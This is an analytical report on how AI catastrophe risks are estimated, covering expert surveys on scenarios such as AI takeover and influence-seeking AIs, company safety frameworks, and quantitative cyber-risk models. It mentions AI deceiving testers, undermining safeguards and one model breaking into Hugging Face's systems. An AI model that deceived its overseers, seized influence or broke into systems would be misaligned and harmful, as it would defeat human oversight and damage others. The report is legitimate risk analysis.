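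Both results can be true, since inconsistent errors can become rarer while making up a larger share of the errors that remain. Larger models behaved less erratically on these questions, so the original result doesn't show that erratic behavior increases with model size.

This criticism applies less to the finding on reasoning length. Accuracy was lower on questions that took longer reasoning, so a score that rises with accuracy would have tended to hide the effect. The main results for Sonnet 4 and the OpenAI models also come from a format where models gave each option a probability, and the problem is less severe in that format.

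Graham's team also built its own test from 175 questions that have a clear answer or high stakes, such as what a model would do if it could copy itself beyond its developers' control. Another model read 20 answers to each question and put answers in the same group if a single agent could sincerely hold them all. The answers from sixteen unmodified OpenAI and Anthropic models averaged about 1.06 groups per question. Models that researchers had trained on narrow sets of bad examples were much less consistent, and one of them gave five incompatible accounts of its identity.

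These short questions can't measure how consistent a model stays during a long task, but they make it less plausible that Sonnet 4's inconsistency about being disconnected is typical of models. Graham and colleagues suggest that some of the inconsistency in other studies comes from ambiguous questions or from models that have no preference between the options.

### Error rate and composition

RobertM also argues that AI companies are working hard to build systems that reliably solve very difficult problems over long periods, and that such systems would have to be coherent. Sohl-Dickstein replies that this confuses the overall error rate with the share of error that comes from variance. He says companies try to reduce the number of errors but make no meaningful effort to change that share.

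He is right that a model can become far more reliable while its remaining errors stay mostly random. But a large cut in errors still requires cutting the most common kind. If 90% of errors come from variance, a company that wants to eliminate 95% of all errors has to eliminate at least 94% of those errors, even if it removes every systematic one. The resulting model would behave much more consistently, and for someone who worries about an AI carrying out a long and harmful plan, that consistency matters more than the mix of remaining errors.

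Hägele and colleagues changed some of their wording after the criticism. Sohl-Dickstein acknowledged that they had written the blog post about the study much more hastily than the paper, and that parts of it were sloppy. In the revised post, they refer to incoherence in errors instead of incoherent models, and explain that their main question is "what do errors look like, rather than how frequently they occur".

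They made a similar change to the paper. The abstract in the conference record of *The Hot Mess of AI* states that models become more incoherent the longer they reason and act, but in another version it is their *failures* that do. The new wording allows for a model that fails rarely and behaves consistently the rest of the time. Both versions predict that AIs will be "less likely" to pursue a misaligned goal consistently.

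## Expert surveys that assume a catastrophe has happened

No AI system has caused an existential catastrophe, so researchers have no cases to count and ask experts for their judgment instead. In some surveys, they ask how likely a catastrophe is. In others, they ask experts to assume that one has happened and say what caused it. The second kind of survey produces failure-mode shares, which show how likely experts think each cause is relative to the others, but not how likely they think a catastrophe is.

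### Five scenarios and "other"

The best-known survey of what might cause an AI catastrophe dates from August 2020. Clarke, Carlier and Schuett sent it to 135 researchers in AI safety and governance, received 75 replies, and published a summary in 2021. Respondents had to assume that an existential catastrophe due to AI had occurred and divide the probability among five scenarios and an "other" option.

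In the "Superintelligence" scenario, named after a book by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, a single AI with hostile goals quickly becomes capable enough to take over the world. Two more scenarios come from *What failure looks like*, an essay by the AI researcher Paul Christiano. In one, developers accidentally train many AIs to seek influence, and these AIs cooperate only until they are strong enough to stop. In the other, AIs pursue goals that are easy to measure instead of what people care about, and humanity permanently loses some of its influence over the future. *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks*, an article about the survey, gives the example of a robot police officer that lowers the reported crime rate by making crimes hard to report.

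In the last two scenarios, people cause the catastrophe, either by fighting a war that would not have happened without AI or by deliberately misusing AI, for instance to design a biological weapon. None of the five scenarios corresponds exactly to scheming. The one with influence-seeking AIs comes closest, but a hostile superintelligence might also deceive its overseers, so the survey results don't include a share for scheming.

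The median share was between 10% and 12.5% for each of the five scenarios and 20% for "other". These medians add up to at most 82.5%, so they don't give a full breakdown of how the catastrophe happened. The means were higher, at 15% to 18% for the five scenarios and 25% for "other", because a few respondents gave very large shares. Each scenario received a share of 70% or more from at least one respondent.

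Few experts found the scenarios about equally likely, even though the averages were similar. Almost two thirds gave 10% or less to at least three scenarios. For "Superintelligence", the lower quartile was 5% and the upper quartile 20%, and for some options the quartiles were up to 31 points apart. Respondents favored different scenarios, which evened out the averages. People in policy leaned slightly towards war and misuse, and people in technical work towards AIs that pursue the wrong goals.

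Respondents also had little confidence in their answers. Their median rating was 2 on a scale from 0 (answers picked at random) to 6 (the certainty one has about a fair die), even though the researchers had asked them to skip any scenario they had thought about for less than an hour.

Sixty-nine percent of respondents had lowered their estimate for "Superintelligence" since entering the field. Clarke, Carlier and Schuett point out that these respondents may have become more worried that something else would happen first, which would reduce the scenario's share even if they found it as plausible as before.

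### What counted as a catastrophe

The survey used an unusually broad definition of the assumed catastrophe, covering any existential catastrophe that humanity could have avoided by developing, deploying or governing AI differently. One reader noticed that this seemed to include a nuclear war in 2050 that a well-designed AI would have prevented, had anyone built one. The researchers replied that they had meant to include such cases but should have made this clear. A respondent who counted them would probably give larger shares to "other" than one who didn't, even if both expected the same future.

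Another critic objected to combining catastrophes from too much AI with catastrophes from too little, because preventing the two would require opposite policies. The researchers replied that they wanted to know what people thought would go wrong, and that a different survey could cover what to do about it.

The scenarios also overlap. Their descriptions remove some of the overlap, for instance by excluding from misuse any war that AI had brought about. But if many AIs seek influence and one suddenly outgrows the rest and takes over, a respondent could reasonably choose either of two scenarios. The researchers acknowledged this limitation and advised readers to treat the results as a rough guide.

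*Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks* also reports that respondents' median estimate of the overall chance of an AI catastrophe was about 10%, with individual estimates from 0.1% to 100%. Two respondents who gave a scenario the same share could therefore differ by as much as a thousandfold on its absolute probability.

### Surveys that ask how likely a catastrophe is

In a 2023 survey by Grace and colleagues, 1,321 AI researchers estimated the chance that AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median was 5%. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) reports that the middle 90% of answers ran from 0% to 70%. The mean was 16.2%, compared with 50.5% among an audience at Harvard asked almost the same question before a public event on AI risk (*Views on AI Existential Risk Before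 and After a Public Event*, 2026). People who choose to attend such an event are probably more worried than most.

In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), 272 experts estimated the absolute probability that each of 24 risks would lead to a catastrophic outcome within five years if no new measures were taken to prevent it. "Catastrophic" meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in financial losses. The experts gave 18 of the risks a probability of at least 10%.

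Those 18 figures add up to at least 180%, so they can't be shares of one total. They also don't give the chance of at least one catastrophe. If each risk had a 10% chance, that chance would be 85% if the risks were independent, but only 10% if they always occurred together. Saeri and colleagues didn't ask for this joint probability, and they expect the outcomes to be correlated. The categories overlap, since an AI that helps someone make a bioweapon fits both "dangerous capabilities" and "weapons & cyberattacks". Because experts rated only the risks they knew about, each figure comes from a different set of experts.

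The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports forecasts from a panel of AI experts, members of the public and "superforecasters", who have a record of accurate predictions. The institute asked them in May and June 2026 about catastrophes of two sizes. Some questions were conditional on how fast AI progresses until 2030.

| Respondents | Event | By | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
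| Researchers surveyed in 2023 | AI causes extinction or similar disempowerment | No date | 5% (median) |
| Forecasting Research Institute experts | AI-related catastrophe kills over 10% of people within five years, if progress is slow | 2100 | 2% (median) |
| Forecasting Research Institute experts | The same, if progress is rapid | 2100 | 10% (median) |
| Saeri and colleagues' experts | Dangerous AI capabilities cause over a million deaths, $100 billion in losses or similar harm | 2030 | 21.5% (mean) |
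| Forecasting Research Institute experts | AI-driven event kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion in damage | 2050 | 62% (median) |

All five are absolute probabilities, but they concern such different events that a reader can't tell from them which group is the most worried.

The cause that experts expect also depends on the event. For the event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage, panelists most often expected errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure and cyberattacks, followed by military systems. Deliberate use of AI as a weapon and transport accidents ranked lower. Respondents to the 2021 survey, who had to imagine the loss of humanity's future, put half of the probability on misaligned AI. They were different people answering almost six years earlier, which could explain some of the difference. The severity of the event plausibly matters too, since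 a power failure could kill 50 people but is unlikely to end humanity.

### AI's share of all catastrophes

The Forecasting Research Institute also asked for the chance of a global catastrophe from any cause, and divided each person's figure for AI by their figure for all causes. The median expert attributes 67% of the risk this century to AI if AI progress is rapid, and about 30% if it is slow.

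The same people gave both quantities, so we can check why AI's share changes. With rapid progress, the medians are 10% for AI and 15% for all causes, leaving 5 percentage points for other causes. With slow progress, 2% for AI and a 30% share imply a total of about 7%, again leaving roughly 5 points. This is only approximate, because medians don't divide exactly. AI's share more than doubles with rapid progress because the risk from AI is five times as high, while the other risks hardly change.

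This share has a different conditioning event from the shares in the 2021 survey, which concern one scenario among AI catastrophes. The two fit together as follows:

P(scenario) = P(catastrophe from any cause) × AI's share × scenario's share of AI catastrophes

In 2020, Toby Ord put the total risk to humanity by 2100 at about one in six, with about 10 percentage points from AI, according to *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025). AI therefore accounts for about 60% of the total risk. If a scenario accounted for 12.5% of AI catastrophes, its absolute probability would be about 1.25% (1/6 × 60% × 12.5%). This calculation is valid only if all three factors use the same definition of catastrophe.

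The forecasting website Metaculus includes a question in its *Ragnarök Question Series* on whether a global catastrophe, if one occurs, will be due to an AI failure mode. The latest forecast, from 468 people, is 25%. An earlier forecast was 37%. At that time, Metaculus forecasters also saw a 30% chance that the world's population would fall by at least 10% over some five-year period before 2100. If that is the catastrophe they had in mind, the two forecasts together imply about an 11% chance of one caused by AI.

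The drop from 37% to 25% could have happened without forecasters thinking AI is safer. If they had become more afraid of nuclear war and raised their estimate of the chance of a catastrophe from any cause to 44%, the same 11 points for AI would be 25% of that total.

Metaculus asks about each cause separately, so the shares need not add up to 100%. In one earlier set of forecasts, the shares for nuclear war, AI, natural pandemics, climate change, nanotechnology and "other" added up to 105%, even without bioengineering. The number of forecasters also varies by question. When the forecast for "other risks" was 20.6%, only 30 people had contributed to it, while hundreds had answered the question about AI.

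### Counting votes

Some surveys report the percentage of respondents who chose an answer, which is easy to mistake for a mode share. Kauk put the 2023 question to 241 language models and asked each for the most likely primary cause. The median probability of catastrophe was 10%, and 88% of answers gave loss of control over AI as the cause. If every model had given loss of control a 40% chance of being the cause and three alternatives 20% each, 100% of answers would have named it, even though its share was only 40%. The answers are also weak evidence about AI risk, since they probably repeat what people have written. 18% of the explanations mentioned surveys, experts or forecasters.

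The same caution applies to the question in which Saeri and colleagues asked experts to pick their three greatest concerns. Weapons and cyberattacks ranked first, picked by 26.8% of the experts. The risk of overreliance on AI and unsafe use ranked eighth, but only twentieth of the 24 risks by expected severity.

The Forecasting Research Institute has made this mistake too. It asked experts what percentage of its panel would say in 2030 that AI progress had been rapid. The average answer was 23%, which the institute's report presented as the probability of rapid progress. The institute corrected the wording after readers objected in the comments on *Introducing LEAP*, the announcement of the panel.

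Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 AI experts. About 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that people generally overstate those risks. At least a fifth must therefore have agreed with both statements. The two views are consistent, because someone who puts the risk at 2% may think that it deserves attention and that colleagues who say 50% are exaggerating. These percentages measure agreement with statements, not failure rates or the shares of different failure modes.

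### Combining experts who disagree

Suppose expert A thinks an AI catastrophe has a 50% chance of happening and that scheming would cause 80% of such catastrophes, while expert B puts these figures at 2% and 10%.

| | Chance of catastrophe | Scheming's share | Chance of catastrophe from scheming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert A | 50% | 80% | 40% |
| Expert B | 2% | 10% | 0.2% |
| Average | 26% | 45% | 20.1% |

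The average of the two shares is 45%, but scheming's share of the averaged risk is 77%, since the chance of catastrophe from scheming is 20.1% and the chance of any catastrophe is 26%.

The 77% is also an average of the experts' shares, but it weights each expert by how likely they think a catastrophe is, so A counts 25 times as much as B. This is reasonable for someone who gives each expert's whole view an even chance of being right and wants to know what to expect if a catastrophe happens, because a catastrophe would be evidence for the view of A, who thought it quite likely, over that of B, who thought it very unlikely. The 77% is also the share of the combined risk that would disappear if somebody eliminated scheming and no other danger took its place.

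The 45% describes expert opinion about causes, with both experts weighted equally. It can also be the better forecast if judging how likely a catastrophe is and judging what would cause it take different skills. Expert A may be a pessimist with no special insight into what would go wrong. In that case, one could average the chances of catastrophe and the shares separately and multiply the results, which puts the chance of a catastrophe from scheming at 11.7% instead of 20.1%.

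Published averages don't show whether the experts who think a catastrophe is more likely also give scheming a higher share. If A had given scheming 10% and B 80%, the average share would still be 45% and the average chance of catastrophe 26%, but scheming would account for 13% of the combined risk instead of 77%.

Some real gaps are larger than the one between A and B. In *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, a group of concerned experts put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, while a group of skeptics put it at 0.12%. If the concerned group attributed 80% of its risk to scheming and the skeptics attributed 10%, scheming would make up 79.6% of the combined risk, so the skeptics' opinion about causes would make almost no difference. In the 2021 survey, overall estimates ran from 0.1% to 100%, so the most pessimistic respondent would count 1,000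 times as much as the most optimistic. Readers can apply either method if a survey publishes each person's rate and shares together, but not if it publishes only separate medians.

### Whether a share is easier to judge than a rate

People may judge shares better than absolute probabilities, because someone comparing two scenarios can ignore whatever affects both equally, such as how soon very powerful AI arrives. If experts exaggerate the probability of every scenario by the same factor, their shares will still be right. Similarly, the 1975 reactor study could have ranked accidents correctly while underestimating the probability of all of them.

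Absolute estimates of very unlikely events can change greatly with the wording of the question. In one forecasting tournament, the public's median estimate of existential risk was 5% with one phrasing and one in 15 million with another. Social pressure may also distort these estimates. In a comment on *Existential risk from AI survey results*, a researcher recalled feeling uneasy about answering 65% in an August 2020 survey when respected colleagues would probably say 10%.

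However, *Subjective probability assessment in decision analysis* (2005) found that people who divide probability among listed options are biased towards equal shares. They seem to start from an equal division and adjust too little. The bias was weaker among people who knew the subject better, but even top experts in decision analysis showed it.

The 2021 survey had six options, so an equal division would give each about 17%. The means for the five named scenarios were 15% to 18%. The median respondent's total for the three scenarios about misaligned AI was 50%, which also matches an equal division. If the survey had combined those three into one option and kept war, misuse and "other", an equal division would have given misaligned AI only 25%. Most respondents gave quite unequal shares, so a bias toward equal division can't fully explain the averages, but it could still have moved them substantially.

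Experiments with fault trees point to two related problems. *Fault trees* (1978) found that people hardly noticed when researchers left causes out of a tree, and that they judged a cause more important when it was shown as two branches. *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees* (Russo and Kolzow, 1994) confirmed that when a cause is removed from the list, people don't move all of its probability to "all other", partly because they don't think of unlisted causes. The 20% for "other" in the 2021 survey may therefore be too low, although it was the highest median of the six.

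People's tendency to give each option an equal share can also affect absolute probabilities. In a 2003 experiment, people read part of a recommendation letter and estimated the applicant's chance of getting a job. The median estimate was 40% when the question suggested two outcomes, success or failure, and 23% when it suggested a choice among all the applicants. Ding and Feldman repeated this and related experiments with 603 Americans in *Revisiting Partition Priming in judgment under uncertainty* and found mostly the same pattern, but weaker effects. A yes-or-no question about human extinction may likewise lead people who know little about it to give answers closer to 50%.

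Experts disagree by much larger factors about the chance of catastrophe than about the shares. This is only weak evidence that the shares are more accurate, because the bias towards dividing them equally would also make experts agree. Nobody can check either kind of forecast against existential catastrophes.

The smaller events in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey offer a better test. The median expert gives a 62% chance of an AI-driven event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050, and a 50% chance that such an event, if it happens, will happen by 2035, which implies about a 31% chance by 2035. Once several such events have happened, researchers could compare their number and causes with what the panel expected, though people who can predict the causes of a blackout may not be able to predict the causes of extinction.

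## How companies, regulators and risk modellers choose which threats to study

AI companies have to decide which dangers to test for before experts agree on how likely those dangers are. Some expert estimates of the chance of an AI catastrophe differ by a factor of 100 or more. The largest developers publish frameworks that explain how they choose threats. Most of the criteria in these frameworks concern how bad a harm would be and whether anyone can test for it, and few concern how often it would happen.

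### OpenAI's five criteria

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers abilities that could lead to severe harm, which it defines as harm that kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or does economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. The company tracks an ability most closely if the risk meets five criteria:

- **Plausible:** there is an identifiable causal path from the ability to severe harm.
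- **Measurable:** OpenAI can build or adopt tests that closely track the potential for that harm.
- **Severe:** at least one plausible threat model leads to harm above the threshold.
- **Net new:** nobody could cause the harm at that scale, at that cost or with those attackers using the tools of 2021.
- **Instantaneous or irremediable:** people feel the harm at once, or nobody has a feasible way to remedy it.

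OpenAI's criteria don't include frequency. A causal path could count as plausible whether it leads to disaster one time in ten or one time in ten million. The "net new" criterion works against frequent harms, because it excludes those that people already suffer every day on the same scale. The criteria therefore favor threats with no past cases from which to calculate a rate.

| Threat | Status | Reason |
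|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, AI that speeds up AI research | Tracked | Meets all five criteria |
| Nuclear and radiological weapons | Under research | Nobody can fully study the threat outside a classified setting |
| AI that undermines its safeguards, for example by deception | Under research | Not yet measurable enough, or no direct harm by itself |
| Political persuasion and manipulation | Outside the framework | Doesn't fit the criteria, which require severe harm |

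A nuclear weapon could kill thousands of people, so it would be on OpenAI's tracked list if severity were the only criterion. OpenAI classes deception as a research area partly because it is hard to measure, but that difficulty also makes a model that deceives its testers dangerous. Once a model becomes dangerous in a tracked area, OpenAI does take deception into account by requiring safeguards that withstand any ability testers have found that could undermine them. This requirement doesn't cover abilities the testers missed.

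OpenAI considers probability only after it has chosen a threat. Its framework has two danger thresholds, "High" for a model that significantly increases an existing risk and "Critical" for one that creates an unprecedented kind of threat. A model reaches the High threshold for biology if it gives people with basic training meaningful help in creating known biological threats. OpenAI associates this with a higher "likelihood and frequency" of attacks, but without a starting rate, that doesn't show how many attacks to expect. If AI doubled the rate, there would be two attacks per century if the starting rate were one per century, and 200 if it were one per year.

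OpenAI then judges how likely severe harm would be with safeguards in place. It releases a High model only if the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk, a standard with no numerical threshold. A critic objected in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* that it is "very unclear what level of assurance would suffice". Fortune (2025) reported that experts were split over the revision, with supporters praising its clearer risk categories and its attention to emerging threats such as AI that copies itself.

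### A lower bar and a different list

OpenAI's second framework, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, describes how the company complies with California's law on frontier models and with the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which helps providers meet their duties under the AI Act. The framework covers risks that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from a single incident. This financial threshold is at least a hundred times lower than the one in the *Preparedness Framework*.

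The list of threats is also different. It includes cyberattacks, loss of control over a model, "harmful manipulation" such as election interference, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The EU code has the same four categories. Harmful manipulation is close to the persuasion risk that OpenAI left out of its other framework. The two lists differ on manipulation because the documents define the relevant harms differently and serve different purposes. OpenAI cites no new evidence about how often AI manipulates people.

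The AI Act defines risk as the combination of the probability of a harm and its severity. OpenAI says it estimates both for three of the four categories and is still working out how to assess the fourth, manipulation. But OpenAI's published risk tiers describe what a model can do and contain no probabilities. The top tier for cyberattacks, for example, includes a model that can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. To estimate the probability of harm, a regulator would also need to know how many people would use such a model to attack someone and how often they would succeed.

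### Google DeepMind and Anthropic

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) also focuses on severe risks from powerful abilities. It is built around "critical capability levels", the points at which a model could become dangerous without extra protection. Google DeepMind (2025) described the framework as addressing risks "in proportion to their severity". This rule is reasonable when threats are about equally likely. But if one threat is ten times as severe as another and a thousand times less likely, the rule gives it more attention even though its expected harm is a hundredth of the other's.

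In April 2026, Google DeepMind added a category of "tracked capability levels" to its Frontier Safety Framework in some areas. An outside review, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, welcomed the change but concluded that the framework still relies on internal judgment with limited external accountability.

Anthropic originally used capability thresholds too. Its first policy, from 2023, matched levels of ability with the protections needed to keep catastrophic risk acceptable, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. Anthropic promised to pause development if it couldn't put those protections in place in time. It substantially rewrote the policy in February 2026, and the current version, *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), includes regular risk reports and rules for their external review.

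Anthropic's first report under its rewritten policy assesses how much catastrophic risk its systems pose, given their abilities and the measures that limit the risk. This is closer to estimating actual risk than a capability threshold is, because a capable model with strong protections may be safer than a weaker model with none. The report covers only "a small number of particularly salient catastrophic risks". Even if each of these is low, the total risk from Anthropic's models could be higher, because many omitted risks could add up.

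### The first model at the Critical threshold

On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra, a model in development, had reached its framework's Critical threshold for cyberattacks. The framework requires OpenAI to halt development of a Critical model until the company has specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI tightened its security and paused the work on Astra that didn't yet meet the new requirements.

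OpenAI also slowed other work, partly because a different model had broken into Hugging Face's systems. It paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release and put its largest planned training run of this kind on hold, according to its paper *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). On September 1, OpenAI confirmed in *Path to Astra* that Astra had reached the Critical threshold.

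OpenAI took these steps without publishing an estimate of how many attacks Astra might cause. A capability threshold makes this possible because a company can test a model's abilities within days, while measuring how often people use the model to cause harm could take years. The early warning about Astra's abilities proved correct, but that doesn't show how much harm the pause prevented, which would depend on what Astra or its users would otherwise have done.

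OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the activity it monitors, and reports that its stricter security standards delayed research.

Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI was rewriting its *Preparedness Framework*, most of which dates from 2023. In its August announcement, OpenAI promised to cover training as well as release, but gave no new criteria for choosing threats. In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to document the safety of a major reinforcement learning run before continuing it. Ideally, the documentation would be a *safety case*, a structured argument from evidence about risk, like those used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI acknowledges that making safety cases for AI as rigorous as those will be hard.

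### Building a rate from a chain of steps

Risk modellers try to supply the missing rates by breaking a threat into steps, estimating a number for each step and multiplying the numbers, much as reliability engineers do in criticality analysis. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), a technical report from the AI risk organization SaferAI, presents nine such models, which estimate how much AI adds to the risk of cyberattacks based on its performance on two benchmarks. The benchmarks are Cybench, which consists of problems from hacking competitions, and BountyBench, which is based on real software flaws for which companies paid rewards.

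A simple model of a criminal threat has four factors:

expected harm per year = number of attackers × attempts per attacker × P(an attempt succeeds) × harm per success

An attempt usually has to pass several steps, so its chance of success is itself a product:

P(success) = P(step 1) × P(step 2 given step 1) × P(step 3 given steps 1 and 2)

Suppose AI leads more criminal groups to try to break into companies' networks and lock their data for ransom, lets each group make more attempts, and improves their chances at two of the three steps in an attack.

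| Input or result | Without AI | With AI | 90% range with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal groups | 100 | 150 | 75 to 300 |
| Attempts per group per year | 20 | 30 | 15 to 60 |
| Chance of getting into the network | 10% | 15% | 10% to 23% |
| Chance of then gaining control of it | 40% | 60% | 40% to 90% |
| Chance of then locking the data undetected | 50% | 50% | 33% to 75% |
| Loss per successful attack | $5 million | $5 million | $1.7 million to $15 million |
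| **Successful attacks per year** | 40 | about 200 | 60 to 680 |
| **Total loss per year** | $200 million | $1 billion | $200 million to $5.2 billion |

AI increases four of the inputs by half each, which makes the total loss about five times as large (1.5⁴ ≈ 5.1), so anyone who looks at only one input will underestimate how much worse the threat has become.

To use benchmark scores in a risk model, experts have to estimate what the scores mean for a real attack, because an AI model that solves 60% of hacking problems won't necessarily get into 60% of companies. SaferAI used a *Delphi study*, in which experts typically give estimates separately, see a summary of the group's answers and then revise their own. For example, an expert might judge that a model with a certain score would raise the chance of getting into a network from 10% to 15%.

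SaferAI also had language models stand in for experts, so the estimates can be updated with little effort when a new AI model comes out. But language models learn from much of the same text, so agreement among ten simulated experts is much weaker evidence than agreement among ten people with separate experience. Also, once AI models solve nearly every problem in the benchmarks, further progress no longer raises the score, and the experts have nothing to base a higher estimate on.

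The last column of the example shows how uncertainty accumulates. In a *Monte Carlo simulation*, which SaferAI also uses, a computer picks a value for each input from its range, multiplies the values together and repeats this many times. If the errors in the six inputs are independent, some estimates will be too high and others too low, and 90% of the results will fall between about $200 million and $5.2 billion. If the errors all go in the same direction, perhaps because the same pessimistic experts supplied every estimate, the range widens to about $25 million to $41 billion.

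The simulation also shows that the loss per successful attack is the estimate most worth improving. If researchers knew this figure exactly, the range with independent errors would narrow to between about $300 million and $3.4 billion.

The relative effect of AI on losses can be easier to estimate than the total loss. Suppose analysts put the loss per attack at $5 million and estimate that total losses are five times as high with AI as without it. If the true loss per attack is $10 million, both totals double, but the ratio stays the same. That ratio may be enough for a developer who wants to know how much a new AI model adds to the threat, but an insurer that has to pay the claims needs the total.

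### One step or the whole attack

In the example, an attacker who has already entered a network gains control of it 60% of the time with AI. A researcher could measure a rate like this by placing an AI agent inside a test network. A newspaper that then reported that AI attacks succeed 60% of the time would overstate the success rate by a factor of 13, because only 4.5% of attempts pass all three steps (0.15 × 0.6 × 0.5). A given company's risk of suffering a successful attack in a year is lower still, about one in 5,000 if there are a million companies and each attack hits a different one.

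The opposite mistake is to multiply separately measured success rates for each step. Suppose half of all attempts come from skilled attackers, who pass each of three steps 50% of the time, and half come from unskilled attackers, who pass each step 10% of the time. The average success rate at each step is 30%, which suggests that 2.7% of attempts succeed (0.3³). The actual figure is 6.3%, because skilled attackers succeed in 12.5% of their attempts and unskilled attackers in 0.1%. Most attackers who reach the later steps are skilled, so the success rate at those steps is higher than 30%. The modeller has to estimate the success rate at each step among the attackers who reach it.

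Attackers can also retry a failed step. If a step works 40% of the time and an attacker gets three independent tries, the chance of at least one success is 78%. A risk model with many steps and no retries can therefore make a dangerous threat look nearly impossible.

Even a careful model covers only the kind of attack that someone chose to describe. SaferAI's nine models can help a security team decide which of those threats to address first, but they can't show that a tenth is worse. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), which describes the general method, cites earlier work on adapting probabilistic risk assessment to AI, an approach with which reactor engineers had the same problem.

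### The case for acting without rates

OpenAI's framework briefly defends choosing threats by severity. The company treats past experience with its products as important information, but argues that new threats may require significant safeguards against "harms that have never been realized". If a company had to measure how often a harm occurs before guarding against it, it could guard against a catastrophe only after several had happened.

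The absence of past catastrophes isn't very reassuring either. If AI had been in wide use for three years without a catastrophe, and the annual chance of one had stayed constant, we could rule out with 95% confidence only an annual chance above about 63%. The chance is also unlikely to stay constant when developers release much more capable models every few months.

Decision-makers often don't need an exact rate. Suppose a safeguard costs $500 million a year and would halve the chance of a catastrophe that does $300 billion in damage. It is worth the money if the annual chance of the catastrophe is above about one in 300, so someone who puts that chance at 1% and someone who puts it at 20% should both want the safeguard. There is an additional reason for caution if the harm is irreversible, as extinction is, because a company can later remove a safeguard that proves unnecessary.

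OpenAI applied similar reasoning when it restricted Astra before it was sure what the model could do. Its governance framework describes a general practice of treating models as past a threshold when the company can't rule this out, "even in the absence of direct evidence".

### The case for estimating them anyway

A developer still needs a rough probability to judge whether a safeguard is worth its cost. Without one, the developer can't distinguish a serious threat from one that is only imaginable, and people can imagine many. Safeguards against 1,000 possible catastrophes, at $500 million a year each, would cost $500 billion a year, more than the damage from any one of the catastrophes.

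OpenAI limits its list of threats through its other criteria, especially measurability, but a threat's measurability has little to do with how much harm to expect from it. SaferAI argues for estimating the risk itself. It expects quantitative models to help companies decide what to release and governments set limits on risk, and it notes that similar aims led the nuclear industry to move from qualitative to quantitative assessment. That change corrected some priorities when the 1975 reactor study ranked small, frequent faults above the large pipe breaks that regulators had focused on.

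A focus on severity can also lead developers to neglect harms that are common but small. Suppose chatbots contribute to 100 deaths a year, one at a time, and there is also a one-in-1,000 annual chance of an AI-assisted attack that kills 5,000 people. The attack causes 5 expected deaths a year, a twentieth as many as the chatbots, but the chatbot deaths would never meet a threshold of 50 deaths in a single incident. Jiao and colleagues, who studied incidents involving children, start from the harms that people report most often. They recommend measures such as age checks, which developers would be unlikely to identify by searching for catastrophic abilities.

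OpenAI replies that its other safety work covers less severe harms, and that it set a high bar so that the worst risks get attention "commensurate with their magnitude". It left persuasion out of the *Preparedness Framework*, but it still prohibits political manipulation with its products and investigates influence operations. Whether OpenAI neglects common harms therefore depends on how much effort it puts into each program, which can't be judged from its criteria for listing catastrophic threats.

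A rough rate helps most when threats differ greatly. The estimate of $200 million to $5.2 billion a year for the invented ransom attacks is precise enough to rank them above a threat that costs $10 million a year, but too imprecise to show whether they belong above one that costs $2 billion.

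## Effects on AI safety research agendas

If researchers often mistook a failure mode's share for its rate, or the reverse, they could spend years on the wrong problems. Nobody appears to have measured how often they confuse the two. Several studies count what AI safety researchers publish, and one surveyed experts on which areas deserve funding, but none examines why researchers choose the problems they do. The claim that this confusion distorts research is therefore an inference from what people have written and what would follow if they acted on it.

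A fairly cheap experiment could test this directly by giving grant-makers the same failure data, either as shares or as rates, and comparing how they divide a budget. The budget experiments by Elga and colleagues come closest, but their participants were members of the public, and the experiments varied the description of the chance of survival, not whether people saw shares or rates.

### What researchers publish

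In *Whose Safety?*, Silva (2026) used language models to classify 69,290 papers from ten AI conferences, dated 2020 to 2025, from their titles and abstracts. Of these, 2,182 are mainly about AI safety, which Silva defines as aligning, interpreting or securing highly capable systems. Among the safety papers, 72% are about interpretability (the study of a model's internal workings), red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses) or training models to behave as intended.

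| Main topic | Safety papers, 2020–2025 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 761 | 34.9% |
| Red-teaming | 422 | 19.3% |
| Alignment training | 398 | 18.2% |
| Scheming and deception | 14 | 0.6% |
| Tests for dangerous capabilities | 11 | 0.5% |
| Control (limiting the harm a scheming AI could do) | 2 | 0.1% |
| Biological risks | 1 | less than 0.1% |

The last four topics are close to the threats that companies name in their safety frameworks, but together they make up only 1.3% of the papers. Silva concludes that the catastrophic risks used to justify the field in public are almost absent from its peer-reviewed work.

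That conclusion is too strong if it means that hardly anyone works on these risks. This count lists each paper under only one main topic, so an interpretability paper that aims to detect deception doesn't appear under deception. Safety researchers also publish a lot outside conferences. One yearly review of technical AI safety includes blog posts and papers from any source (*Methodology*). For the year to November 2025, it lists 22 papers on control, compared with Silva's two in six years. It estimates that between 5 and 50 people work full time on control, and between 100 and 200 on reverse-engineering models. These ranges are wide, the categories overlap, and the review leaves out misuse and policy, so its figures can't give shares of all safety work.

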